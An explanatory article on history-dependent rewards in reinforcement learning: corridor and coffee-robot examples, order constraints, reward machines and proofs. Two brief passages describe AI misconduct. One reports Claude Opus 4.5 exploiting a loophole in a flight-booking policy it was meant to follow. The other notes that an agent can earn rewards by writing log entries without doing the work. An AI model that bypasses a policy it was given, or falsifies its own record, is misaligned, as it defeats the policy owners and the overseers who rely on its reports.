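# Rewarding an agent only after it completes a sequence of sub-tasks

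## Rewards, states and histories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback, called rewards. Nobody shows the agent the right action. It changes its behaviour to increase the total reward it receives. Researchers have used this method to train Go programs, robot controllers and language models.

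Most reward rules depend only on the agent's current state, but some tasks need rewards that also depend on what happened earlier. A robot that delivers coffee in an office should be rewarded only if somebody had asked for coffee, and a cup on a desk looks the same whether or not anyone did. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used this example in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) to argue that a reward often depends on a course of events and is hard to assign to a single moment.

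The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

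Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3. Given the battery level and the action, the robot's earlier history doesn't help predict the next reward.

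The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards over an episode, that is, over one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) calculates that when γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore makes the agent hurry. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 1, every move in every cell of Murphy's small grid world example has the same value, because an agent that wanders off can still reach the goal later.

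The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on this recursion, which assumes that a state's value does not depend on how the agent reached it.

### Two kinds of reward function

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Bacchus and colleagues define the reward on the state alone, R(s). Murphy also allows R(s, a), which adds the action, and R(s, a, s′), which adds the next state. The last form includes the other two as special cases.

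A history is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the episode up to now. (Other names for it are trajectory and, for software agents, trace.) A history-dependent reward takes the whole of this sequence as its input. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) defines the general case as a function

R : (States × Actions)* → ℝ

where the star stands for finite sequences of any length and ℝ for the real numbers. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) leaves out the actions and defines the function on sequences of states. Either way the function yields a number at every step, for the history up to that step. The future plays no part, since on Bacchus and colleagues' view an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened.

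Every Markov reward is technically a function of the history, but it depends only on the last step. A reward is called "history-dependent" or "non-Markovian" only if two histories that can both occur end with the same state, action and next state but give different average rewards.

A designer can write down a Markov reward for a small problem as a table with one entry per step the agent might take, but a table can't hold a reward defined over histories, because there are infinitely many of them. Bacchus and colleagues also let the policy map histories to actions, because the best action now may depend on what the agent did earlier. The return is still a discounted sum of rewards.

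### A corridor with two places

For example, a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 in order. Place A is cell 1 and place B is cell 5. The robot can step left or right, and the state is the number of the cell it is in. Entering B ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if the robot has already been in A, and 0 if it has not. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

A robot that heads straight for B arrives after two steps and earns nothing. One that goes to A first needs six steps and earns 1 on the sixth, a return of γ⁵, or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. Both histories finish with exactly the same step: in cell 4, move right, arrive in cell 5. The first pays 0 and the second pays 1, so the reward is history-dependent by the test above. (That no Markov reward on the cell numbers could do the same job is a stronger claim and takes a proof of its own.)

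The problem with the reward also affects the policy and the value function. In cell 3 the robot should go left the first time and right the second, but a policy that depends only on the cell number must always choose the same direction or choose at random. The value of cell 4 also depends on the robot's history. If the robot has already visited A, it is one step from a reward of 1. Otherwise, the best it can do is walk back to A and return, which takes seven steps and has a value of γ⁶, or about 0.53. The Bellman equation needs a single value for cell 4. This is why Bacchus and colleagues wrote that standard optimisation methods, most of which rest on Bellman's principle, do not apply directly to such rewards.

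The robot can't always tell whether it has been in A by remembering a fixed number of recent cells, because it may have spent longer than that moving between cells 3 and 4. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's reward memory length as the smallest number of recent observations that predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does. This length is at most 1 for a Markov reward, but in the corridor it grows with the length of the episode.

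### Delayed, sparse, history-dependent, partially observed

These four properties often occur together, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two reasons for the delay. An action may lead to a reward only after further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key to open a door much later. Or the result may arrive late whatever the agent does in the meantime. Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, mention traffic lights, where the sensible measure of success is the average travel time, which is unknown until the cars have passed.

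A sparse reward is zero at almost every time step. According to the survey, researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones, but either can occur without the other. If only one button among a thousand gives a reward, and gives it the moment the agent presses it, the reward is sparse and immediate. If a walking robot gets a small reward whenever it moves forward, but each reward arrives k time steps late, its rewards are delayed but not sparse. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines reward delay this way, as a shift of rewards by k time steps, with all outstanding rewards given as a lump sum at the last step.

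*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses the words differently. It calls rewards "delayed" if they come only at the end of an episode, and "sparse" if they are neither immediate nor delayed. By that definition, the corridor reward is delayed, but only because reaching B ends the episode. If delay means the time between an action and its reward, the corridor reward is immediate, since it comes as soon as the agent steps into B.

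A problem is partially observed when the agent does not see the full current state. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so many different places can look the same.

The table sorts six rewards by these properties. The entries under "history-dependent" hold only for the state description in the second column.

| Reward | State description | Delayed | Sparse | History-dependent | Partially observed |
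|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for each step forward | position and speed | no | no | no | no |
| The same pay, k steps late | position and speed | yes | no | yes | no |
| Win by checkmate | board and side to move | yes | yes | no | no |
| Half a point for a draw by repetition | board and side to move | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B after A in the corridor | cell number | only for the visit to A | yes | yes | no |
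| Correct turn in a maze, after a sign at the entrance | what the agent sees now | no | no | yes | yes |

A reward can be delayed and still be Markov, as chess shows. Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This reward is sparse and delayed, and the move that decided the game may have come thirty moves earlier. But checkmate can be recognized from the final board alone, so rewarding it requires no record of the game.

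A draw by repetition depends on the history of a chess game, because a player may claim it when the same position occurs for the third time, and the board does not show how often a position has occurred. If a draw gives a reward of 0, as ordinary moves do, repetition affects only whether the game stops, which is part of the transitions. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) distinguishes decision processes that break the Markov condition in their rewards, in their transitions, or in both. With tournament scoring, where a draw is worth half a point, chess breaks it in both. The corridor task breaks it only in the reward, since the next cell always follows from the present cell and the move. Physical control systems often break it only in the transitions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), delays can make the system's next state depend on states and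 actions from several steps back.

Much of the confusion between delay and history comes from cases like the one in the second row of the table. The robot's reward is Markov when it arrives immediately. When it arrives k steps late, the latest step no longer determines it, unless the state also records the last k movements. Ni and colleagues find that a delay of n steps gives a task a reward memory length of n. A reward for checkmate remains Markov, even though it comes at the end of the game, because the board still holds the result of the early moves.

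Han and colleagues combine the two properties in one model, where a reward arrives at the end of an interval and may depend on everything the agent did during it. They also identify a case in which the reward depends on the history but the agent needs no memory. If the delayed reward is just the sum of ordinary per-step rewards withheld until the end of the interval, the best policy can still choose each action from the current state alone. The robot in the corridor does need memory, because the visit to A changes what it should do next.

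Partial observability is the hardest of the four to separate from history dependence, since in both cases the agent may have to remember something. The difference is whether a photograph of the whole present scene would show the missing information. In the corridor, a photograph taken when the reward is due would show the robot in B but not whether it had earned the reward, even though the robot knows exactly where it is and nothing in the present is hidden from it. In a maze where the agent saw a sign at the entrance and must now turn towards one of two goals, a photograph from above would show which goal is the right one, which the agent cannot currently see. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, list the two as separate reasons for using a history-dependent reward: some tasks consist of a sequence of sub-tasks, and some state descriptions leave out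 relevant features.

The maze comes from Ni and colleagues, who built two versions of it to separate memory from delayed reward. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign, walks down a corridor and picks a goal at the junction. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule, so wrong moves are penalized immediately and the only difficulty is remembering the sign. An agent without memory can only guess, for an expected return of 0.5. In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The agent must go and read it, and is rewarded for that first step only at the very end. In training, agents built on transformers, the neural-network architecture behind most language models, solved the passive maze with episodes of up to 1,500 steps but failed the active maze with episodes of only 250.

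The same authors estimated by hand what about thirty existing tasks demand, and found that many tests designed for memory also involve long delays, and that many designed for long delays also require memory. A few tests isolate one from the other. In the "memory length" test of *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the only reward comes at the last step and depends on whether the agent's final action matches a cue from the first step. The agent must remember the cue for the whole episode, but the action that earns the reward is the last one, so there is no delay.

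### Markov relative to a description

Adding information to the state removes the history dependence in both the corridor and the chess draw. If the corridor state records both the current cell and whether the robot has visited A, the final step is either "cell 4, A visited, move right" or "cell 4, A not visited, move right", and a table can assign a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the second. If the chess state includes a count of how often each position has occurred, the current state is enough to identify a draw by repetition, just as it is for checkmate. The corridor, the rules of chess and the behaviour that earns the reward stay the same.

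Removing information from the state can also make a Markov reward history-dependent. If the soda-can robot's state omits the battery reading, the expected reward for a search depends on how long ago the robot last recharged and what it has done since, even though the robot and its reward rule are unchanged.

"Markov" describes a reward together with a state description, not a task. Sutton and Barto make the same point about decision processes as a whole. They call the Markov condition a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state", which must contain whatever in the past makes a difference to the future. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) advise treating anything the agent should have remembered, such as earlier image frames or words, as part of the state by definition.

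The advice always works in the limit, because the state can be the entire history. Murphy notes this, and for that reason says the Markov assumption can be made without loss of generality. This is less helpful to a designer, because a state that contains the whole past never occurs twice in an episode. An agent that treats each state separately therefore learns nothing in one state that it can use in the next. The designer wants a compact addition to the state, like the one mark in the corridor, but Bacchus and colleagues warn that finding one by hand generally "requires considerable cleverness".

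## Tasks in which the order of steps matters

A designer needs to know whether a task calls for an addition to the state before looking for a compact one. Researchers usually argue for history-dependent rewards with examples, a few of which have recurred since the 1990s. In most of these, an agent can reach the same final situation without carrying out the steps properly.

### Coffee, clean hands and elevators

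In their coffee example, Bacchus and colleagues allow for a time limit, so the robot can be rewarded only if the request came within the last k steps. Gaon and Brafman, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, add the condition that the request has not already been fulfilled, because otherwise a single request would let the robot earn a reward for every cup it brought afterwards. They note that an agent that treats this reward as Markov may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of what people ask for.

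Their other example is a reward for serving food, which the agent earns only if it washed its hands earlier and has done nothing since to dirty them. The reward therefore depends on what happens between the steps as well as on their order. An agent that washes its hands, takes out the rubbish and then serves food should earn nothing, because taking out the rubbish dirtied its hands again.

In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux and colleagues imagine a robot that helps elderly or disabled people. It might earn a reward for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and a penalty if the patient takes a second one within that time. It might also earn a reward for visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order and reporting any problems. The paper also mentions an elevator that must move passengers efficiently while giving priority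 to critical customers. Once the last passenger has got out, the state of the building doesn't show whether the critical customers travelled first.

Rens and Raskin mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a specific sequence to avoid disaster, and legal procedures that require documents in a particular order. The only sequence they work out in detail is a treasure hunt.

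Order matters for different reasons in these tasks. In the power plant, doing the steps in the wrong order can cause physical damage. The court's rules do not allow a legal document to be filed too early, even if it is well written. Handling food before washing your hands may leave invisible germs on it. Delivering coffee is useful only if someone has asked for it first.

### Order that the world enforces

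Some tasks can only be completed by doing the steps in the right order. Many examples come from automated planning, where a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes thirty families of standard planning problems. In one of them, a robot moves keys around a map and can enter a locked position only after opening it with a key of the right shape. In another, the planner has to replace a fridge's broken compressor. It must switch the fridge off, then unfasten the screws, and then take the compressor out. A reward for a running fridge with a new compressor doesn't need to specify this order, because the planner can't reach that result any other way.

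Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, give an exact definition. There is a "necessary order" between two facts L and L′ if L′ is false at the start and, for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ,

L′ ∈ Result(I, a₁ … aₙ) implies L ∈ Result(I, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

where I is the initial state and Result is the set of facts that are true after the actions. In words, whenever L′ is true, L was true one step earlier. Every possible action sequence obeys such an order, so a planner that insists on it loses no solutions. It follows that a reward for L′ never pays for a course of events without L, and a separate check for L would add nothing.

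A weaker version applies only to the first time L′ becomes true. In an example from *The LAMA Planner* (2014), a box must be in a particular truck just before it first arrives at place C, but not necessarily before later arrivals. A designer who rewards the agent for every arrival at C therefore cannot assume that the box came by that truck each time.

It can also be hard to establish whether steps must happen in a particular order. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding this is PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a designer may assume that an agent must unlock a door before entering a room, but overlook a second entrance.

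The wrong order may also work but waste steps. Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C. An agent can put A on B first, but it must then remove A before it can move B. Hoffmann and colleagues call it "reasonable" to place B first, but stress that valid plans need not obey such orders. A reward for the finished tower is again enough. If the reward is discounted, it also favours the efficient order, because the agent receives it sooner.

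The power plant is a harder case because the agent can take the steps in the wrong order, which may damage the plant. If the state records damage, a reward for a safe and undamaged reactor seems to cover everything the designer cares about, but it may not teach the agent the right order if accidents are rare. Suppose the wrong order causes an accident once in 10,000 runs. An agent that uses it in 1,000 simulated shutdowns has about a 90% chance of never seeing an accident, in which case its rewards would give it no reason to change. A reward that depended on the sequence would penalize the mistake on the first run.

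### Order that only the specification enforces

In some tasks, only the rules require the steps to happen in a particular order. Together, these rules make up the task's specification. A surgeon can physically operate before the patient consents, and a clerk can release a payment before checking the account number. If the consent or the check comes later, the final situation may still look correct. In the surgeon's case, the patient has had the operation and has signed the form.

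*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added a way to write rules about the order of steps to PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. Gerevini and Long wanted to cover, among other things, legal constraints and operating procedures that "are not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must respect. Earlier versions of PDDL tested a plan's goals only in its final state, but PDDL3 can test the whole sequence of states. Its "sometime-before" operator requires that whenever one condition holds, another has held earlier.

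The same order of steps can be physically necessary in one situation and required only by a rule in another. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* gives the example of a user who asks that a truck refuel before driving. The request is redundant if the tank is empty, because the truck can't leave without fuel. If the tank is half full, the truck could leave at once, and only the request requires it to refuel first.

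Whether the reward rule must enforce the order of steps also depends on how much of the world the simulation includes. In a test problem from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. Nobody can deliver real coffee without fetching it first. But the state in this problem consists only of the agent's position and includes no cup, so an agent that walks straight to the office ends in the same state as one that stopped at the machine. The reward rule therefore has to enforce the order. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes a similar gap for agents that receive an image of the scene, which shows where the agent is now but not which items or places it has already visited.

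A designer can also make a rule impossible to break. The planning version of the elevator problem in *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* has several rules about passengers. Until the elevator has served all the VIPs, it may stop only at floors where a VIP gets on or off. Some passengers must travel without intermediate stops, some need an attendant, and members of certain groups may not ride together. An ordinary elevator could break these rules, but the planning problem writes them as preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before an action is possible. The simulated elevator therefore cannot stop at any other floor while a VIP is unserved. Thiébaux and colleagues suggest rewarding the more desirable sequences of elevator movements instead, so that an elevator can still break a rule but receives less reward if it does.

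The same choice exists outside simulations. A bank can reward a clerk for checking account numbers before releasing payments, or it can install software that blocks payments to unchecked accounts and reward only completed payments. The software is more reliable if the bank controls the system and wants no exceptions. This approach works less well for requiring consent before treatment, since doctors sometimes have to treat unconscious patients. For rules that allow exceptions, Gerevini and Long let the user attach a numerical penalty to each violation, so that a plan may break a rule when the penalty is smaller than the disadvantage of obeying it.

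### The argument, premise by premise

The general case for history-dependent rewards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The designer wants a certain course of events, and does not care only about how it ends.
2. The state does not record whether that course of events took place.
3. A reward that depends only on the state will therefore pay for some courses that the designer does not want.
4. So the reward should depend on the history.

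The order of steps matters when the designer wants a particular course of events. Often, though, the order is only a means to a result, and fixing it rules out better routes. In chess, for example, the goal is to win, regardless of the order in which pieces leave the board. The online notes *3.2 Goals and Rewards* recommend rewarding wins rather than captures, because a program rewarded for captures may pursue them and lose the game.

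Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing AI agents that write software, similarly warns against requiring a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may find a correct path that the tester did not expect. It recommends a looser check, for example by a second language model, that still covers whether the agent's steps were safe.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that following even a sensible order of sub-goals tended to lengthen plans. They extracted likely orders from planning problems and gave the sub-goals to existing planners in that order, as suggestions about what to achieve next. Over eight families of problems, two versions of a planner called FF became consistently faster, and another planner, LPG, became faster in about half of the families. The plans were usually slightly longer, though a few were shorter. A reward that required such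 an order would give an agent no reason to look for a shorter plan that departs from it.

*Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a flight-booking task in which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to apply. The model failed the test as written but got a better outcome for the user. According to the notes, this is a sign that the test was too narrow. That conclusion is fair if the only aim was to serve the user, but if the policy also protected the company that wrote it, the model may have failed at part of the job.

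One way to tell whether order is a means or an end is to ask whether the designer would still object to a missing step if the result were perfect, including the parts that nobody can see. The designer would still object to missing consent, since a successful operation does not excuse operating without permission. Skipping hand-washing would probably be acceptable if the food were certain to be free of germs, because washing would have no further purpose. For coffee, it depends on why the request matters. If a request is only a sign that someone wants coffee, a robot that could recognise this in some other way should bring a cup unasked, but it would wrongly receive nothing under the reward that Bacchus and colleagues describe.

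It may still be worth rewarding a step that is only a means to a result when nobody can observe the result itself. A kitchen can't inspect every plate for germs, so clean hands are its best evidence that the food is clean. If it had a quick and reliable test for germs, it could reward clean food directly and would no longer have this reason to reward clean hands.

Sometimes the final state shows the order of the steps. A court's register lists each document with its date, so someone who sees only the finished register can check the order. A consent form may also show when it was signed.

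In one of Gaon and Brafman's experiments, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid earns a reward for picking up fruit only if it has already cleaned all the stains. They class this reward as history-dependent, but it may not be. The robot's state includes the locations of the stains. If a stain disappears from the state when the robot cleans it, a state without stains shows that the cleaning is done, so the reward doesn't require a record of earlier steps.

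Other marks don't show when the steps happened. The number of pills left in a bottle shows how many the patient has taken, but not whether eight hours passed between doses. The reliability of a record also depends on how it is produced. A court clerk's register is good evidence of when a document arrived, but a log that the agent writes for itself is much weaker, because the agent can earn the reward for a correct log by writing the right entries without doing the work.

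A Markov reward can penalize a violation of the required order when it happens, because the reward is not limited to the final state. In the elevator problem, the simulation tracks who is on board and who has reached their floor, so a penalty for stopping at the wrong floor while a VIP is still waiting needs only the current state. Similarly, if the patient's file is part of the state, a penalty can apply when the surgeon makes the first cut and the file contains no signed form. A check after the operation would miss this violation if someone added the form later.

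A rule about order does not always require a history-dependent reward, because a violation may be visible in the state when it occurs. If the coffee robot's state leaves out earlier requests, it never shows the violation.

Gaon and Brafman also tested versions of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers, called arms. In one version, the agent earns a reward for pulling arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. The state is the same whatever the agent has already pulled, so a Markov reward can only assign a fixed value to each arm, say r₁ for arm 1 and r₃ for arm 3. The correct sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the incorrect sequence 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 then have the same total reward, 4r₁ + r₃.

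Discounting does separate the two sequences. With the discount factor γ, the return of the correct one exceeds that of the incorrect one by

(r₁ − r₃)(1 − γ⁴)

The agent has a reason to prefer one order over the other only if arms 1 and 3 give different rewards. But in that case it does better still by pulling the arm with the higher reward every time, and it never completes the sequence. Gaon and Brafman report that standard learning algorithms settle on a single arm in this problem and receive no reward.

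An agent may have no reason to take the wrong course, even when it would be rewarded for doing so. If the only sink is beside the serving hatch, for example, washing hands may take almost no extra time. But skipping a step is usually quicker, and discounting makes a quicker route worth more.

Results from robotics suggest that such failures are common and that counting completed steps can hide them. *HeLM* (2026) scores robots by the share of required sub-tasks they complete. A robot that performs sub-task R twice and then sub-task B gets two thirds of the marks on a task with three required steps. The paper also reports a strict score, which exposes mistakes in the order and failures to stop when the task is complete. On this score, the comparison systems fell to nearly zero on most of the tasks within a single episode. The robots did not learn from these test scores, but a training reward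 that counted steps in the same way would give credit for the same mistakes.

Even when all three premises hold, the designer may be able to make the wrong order impossible, as with the payment software, or add the missing information to the state. If neither is practical, the reward has to depend on earlier events, but it rarely needs to specify the whole sequence.

*StructRL* (2026) shows how a reward can fix only part of the order. The method divides a robot's task into sub-tasks and lists the prerequisites of each one. The robot acts in short groups of movements, and its reward for group k is

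rₖ = Σᵢ 1ₖ(vᵢ, X(vᵢ)) · λᵢ + 1ₖ(c) · λ_c

Here vᵢ is a sub-task, X(vᵢ) is the set of its prerequisites, and λᵢ is the reward for completing it. The first indicator, 1ₖ(vᵢ, X(vᵢ)), equals 1 if the system detects that the robot has completed vᵢ during group k, all the prerequisites are complete, and the robot has not received this reward before, and 0 otherwise. The last term adds a fixed reward λ_c for completing the whole task.

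This reward depends on the history, since the system must remember which sub-tasks are complete and which it has already rewarded. But the robot may do two sub-tasks in either order if neither is a prerequisite of the other, even indirectly. This answers much of the objection that a fixed order rules out better routes, provided that the prerequisites are real. If the designer lists a step as a prerequisite only out of habit, the reward still rules out good alternatives.

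An agent does not always need a memory to earn a history-dependent reward. Gaon and Brafman found that ordinary algorithms sometimes did well in the grid world by learning one fixed route that happened to include the steps in the right order. In some of their tests, these algorithms beat the methods that tried to learn which past events mattered. This works only if the agent never has to act differently on different visits to the same state, and their preliminary tests suggested that it becomes much less likely in larger worlds.

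### Where each side is right

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, write that history-dependent tasks are arguably "more the norm than Markovian ones" in practice. They give no count, and any count would depend on what each designer included in the state. In one of their two real-world examples, legal filing, the agent needs no record of the past if the state includes the court's dated register. In the other, a plant shutdown, the agent needs a record mainly because accidents are too rare to teach it which order is safe.

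Rewarding only the result is enough for chess, the fridge task and many programming tasks, where any route to the result is acceptable or the environment prevents the bad ones. Tasks that require consent or a payment check need a reward that also checks the process, because a good result does not make up for a missing step. This can still be a Markov reward if the state contains the relevant record when the agent acts. The argument for history-dependent rewards is strongest when an earlier event changes what the agent should do but leaves no reliable trace, as with a spoken request for coffee or the time of a patient's last pill.

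Many jobs include some steps whose order matters and others whose order doesn't. A customer-service agent at a bank, for example, may have to confirm a caller's identity before discussing the account, but can look up past transactions in any order. The reward for that job should depend on when the agent checks the caller's identity, but not on the order of its searches.

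## Whether a richer state description removes the problem

The designer needs the reward in the corridor to depend on history. A short proof shows that no Markov reward has the same effect, even if the designer gives some reward for reaching A and some for reaching B, and chooses the amounts freely.

### A proof for the corridor

Suppose that entering A gives a reward of r_A and entering B gives a reward of r_B, without discounting. Suppose also that the episode continues after the robot enters B, so it can visit the two places in either order. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for visiting A and then B, and 0 otherwise.

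| Course | Total reward | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | r_A | 0 |
| B alone | r_B | 0 |
| B, then A | r_B + r_A | 0 |
| A, then B | r_A + r_B | 1 |

The first two rows force both rewards to be zero, so the total in the last row is zero too.

The designer might drop the exact reward amounts and require only that A followed by B earn more than anything else. Both rewards can then be positive, but the totals in the last two rows are still sums of the same two numbers, so the right order and the wrong order always earn the same total.

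Rewarding every step instead of only the two places doesn't help. In the original corridor, entering B ends the episode. A robot that walks from cell 3 to A and back as far as cell 4 has not finished the task, so its total must be zero after each step. The rewards for the steps 3→2, 2→1, 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4 must therefore all be zero. A robot that walks straight to B takes the steps 3→4 and 4→5 and must also earn nothing, so the reward for 4→5 is zero too. The successful route consists of these six steps, so it also earns nothing. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies each zero reward by some factor.

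The same argument applies to the coffee-and-office grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. One successful route goes left to the coffee machine, back right, and then down twice to the office. The first three steps also occur when an agent fetches coffee but stops short of the office, and the last step also occurs when it walks straight down without coffee. Each step must therefore give zero reward.

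### What discounting can do

As in the bandit problem in the previous section, discounting can break the tie between the two orders. If the episode continues after B, the robot reaches the first place on step 2 and the second on step 6, and its returns are:

A, then B: γr_A + γ⁵r_B

B, then A: γr_B + γ⁵r_A

With γ = 0.9, r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the right order earns 2.39 and the wrong order earns 2.08. The robot has a reason to prefer the right order, but the wrong order still earns 87% as much.

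If r_A stays at 2, a penalty of about 1.31 for entering B reduces the return for the wrong order to zero. The right order then earns 1.03, but a robot that visits A and never enters B earns 1.80, so it does better by leaving the task unfinished.

Any positive reward for entering A also has the bandit problem's weakness, because the robot can collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Doing this forever is worth about 9.5. The designer could reward only the first visit, but that would require the record of earlier visits that the designer was trying to avoid.

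### What forgetting costs the coffee robot

So far, the reward rule has lacked memory. An agent can also lack memory when the reward rule has it, and the coffee robot illustrates the effect. Suppose that in each round there is a probability p that someone has asked for coffee earlier. The robot must decide whether to deliver a cup, but it observes the same thing whether or not someone asked. A requested delivery earns a reward of 1, an unrequested one earns nothing, and every delivery carries a penalty of 0.3.

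A robot that always delivers earns p − 0.3 per round on average. A robot that remembers requests delivers only after a request, and earns an average of p × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7p.

| Chance of a request | Never deliver | Always deliver | Deliver if requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| p = 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.14 |

At p = 0.5, a robot without memory does best to deliver every time, so half of its cups go to people who didn't ask. At p = 0.2, it does best never to deliver, so the people who did ask get nothing. The best policy changes at p = 0.3, where the average reward for a delivery equals its cost. This explains the remark by Gaon and Brafman that such a robot may learn to make coffee always or never. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the result is an average of the first two columns.

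Remembering the request helps the robot most at p = 0.3, where it adds 0.21 to the reward per round. Memory helps little when requests are very rare or almost certain, because a fixed behavior is then nearly always right.

### Whose memory is missing

The coffee reward is correct, since it is given only for requested cups, but the robot can't tell which cups those are. A reward rule needs memory if the correct reward depends on information the state doesn't show, and an agent needs memory if its best action depends on such information. Often both are true, but not always.

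Suppose two passages lead to a lobby, only one of them goes past A, and B lies beyond the lobby. If a robot is to be rewarded at B only when it came past A, computing the reward requires memory, because the last step from the lobby to B is the same whichever passage the robot took. The robot itself can act without memory by always taking the passage past A and then walking on to B.

In the maze with a sign at the entrance, it is the other way round: the agent needs a memory and the reward doesn't.

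If the reward is the only part that lacks memory, a designer can sometimes still use a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. One way is to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action. In the lobby example, this would teach the robot to go past A and on to B. It would also reward a robot that stopped halfway, so the reward would no longer measure whether the robot had done the task.

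This method fails in the original corridor, where the robot must turn different ways in cell 3 on different visits. Even if the reward rule keeps track of A, a robot without memory does badly there. If it picks its direction by a fair coin toss in cells 2 and 3 and steps right in cells 1 and 4, its expected return at γ = 0.9 is about 0.12, compared with 0.59 for a robot with memory.

### Adding a mark to the state

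The standard response is to add the missing fact to the state. In the corridor, one bit recording whether the robot has visited A makes the reward Markov, so the Bellman equation applies again. The table gives the best action and its value for γ = 0.9.

| Cell | A not yet visited | A visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot occur | right, 0.73 |
| 2 | left, 0.66 | right, 0.81 |
| 3 | left, 0.59 | right, 0.90 |
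| 4 | left, 0.53 | right, 1.00 |

Cell 4 had no single value before, but now has one for each setting of the mark. Each value is 0.9 times the value of the state the best action leads to, except in the last row on the right, where the next step earns the reward.

*RM-VLM* (2026) gives the general form of the reply. Let S be the set of ordinary states and U a finite set of memory states that summarise what has happened. A reward that is non-Markovian over S can then be Markovian over S × U, the set of all pairs (s, u), and the agent learns a policy π(a | s, u) that chooses an action a based on both s and u. The main advantage is that standard learning algorithms work again, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains.

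Gaon and Brafman write that such an addition is always possible "except for pathological cases". Some rewards need more than a finite memory. For example, a robot rewarded whenever it has visited A exactly as often as B needs a count that can grow forever if the episode has no time limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines, the usual form of finite memory, also can't express goals over infinite sequences, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. These limits seldom matter for a list of sub-tasks the agent is supposed to finish.

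The practical costs matter more often. Someone has to know what to record. In the corridor this is obvious, but Gaon and Brafman point out that the earlier methods for extending the state needed complete knowledge of both the environment and the reward. An agent that starts with a fixed set of state variables and learns by trial has neither. (Their own method tries to learn the missing memory from records of rewarded and unrewarded episodes.)

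Sometimes even the designer can't name the relevant fact. Murphy describes training an agent in the video game Minecraft on goals stated in ordinary language, such as shearing a sheep to get wool. The designers could not read the game's underlying state, and a single frame may not show whether the agent has reached such a goal, so they trained a model to score how well the last few frames of video matched the written goal. This avoids choosing a mark for every goal, but it only works if the evidence is still in those frames.

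The agent must also have access to the added information. In the image-based tasks of *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, for example, the picture doesn't show the current memory state of the machine that tracks the agent's task. If only the reward program has the mark, the reward is Markov in the richer state, but the agent's problem is partially observed. The coffee robot would still earn 0.2 per round at p = 0.5, no matter how accurately the reward program logged requests.

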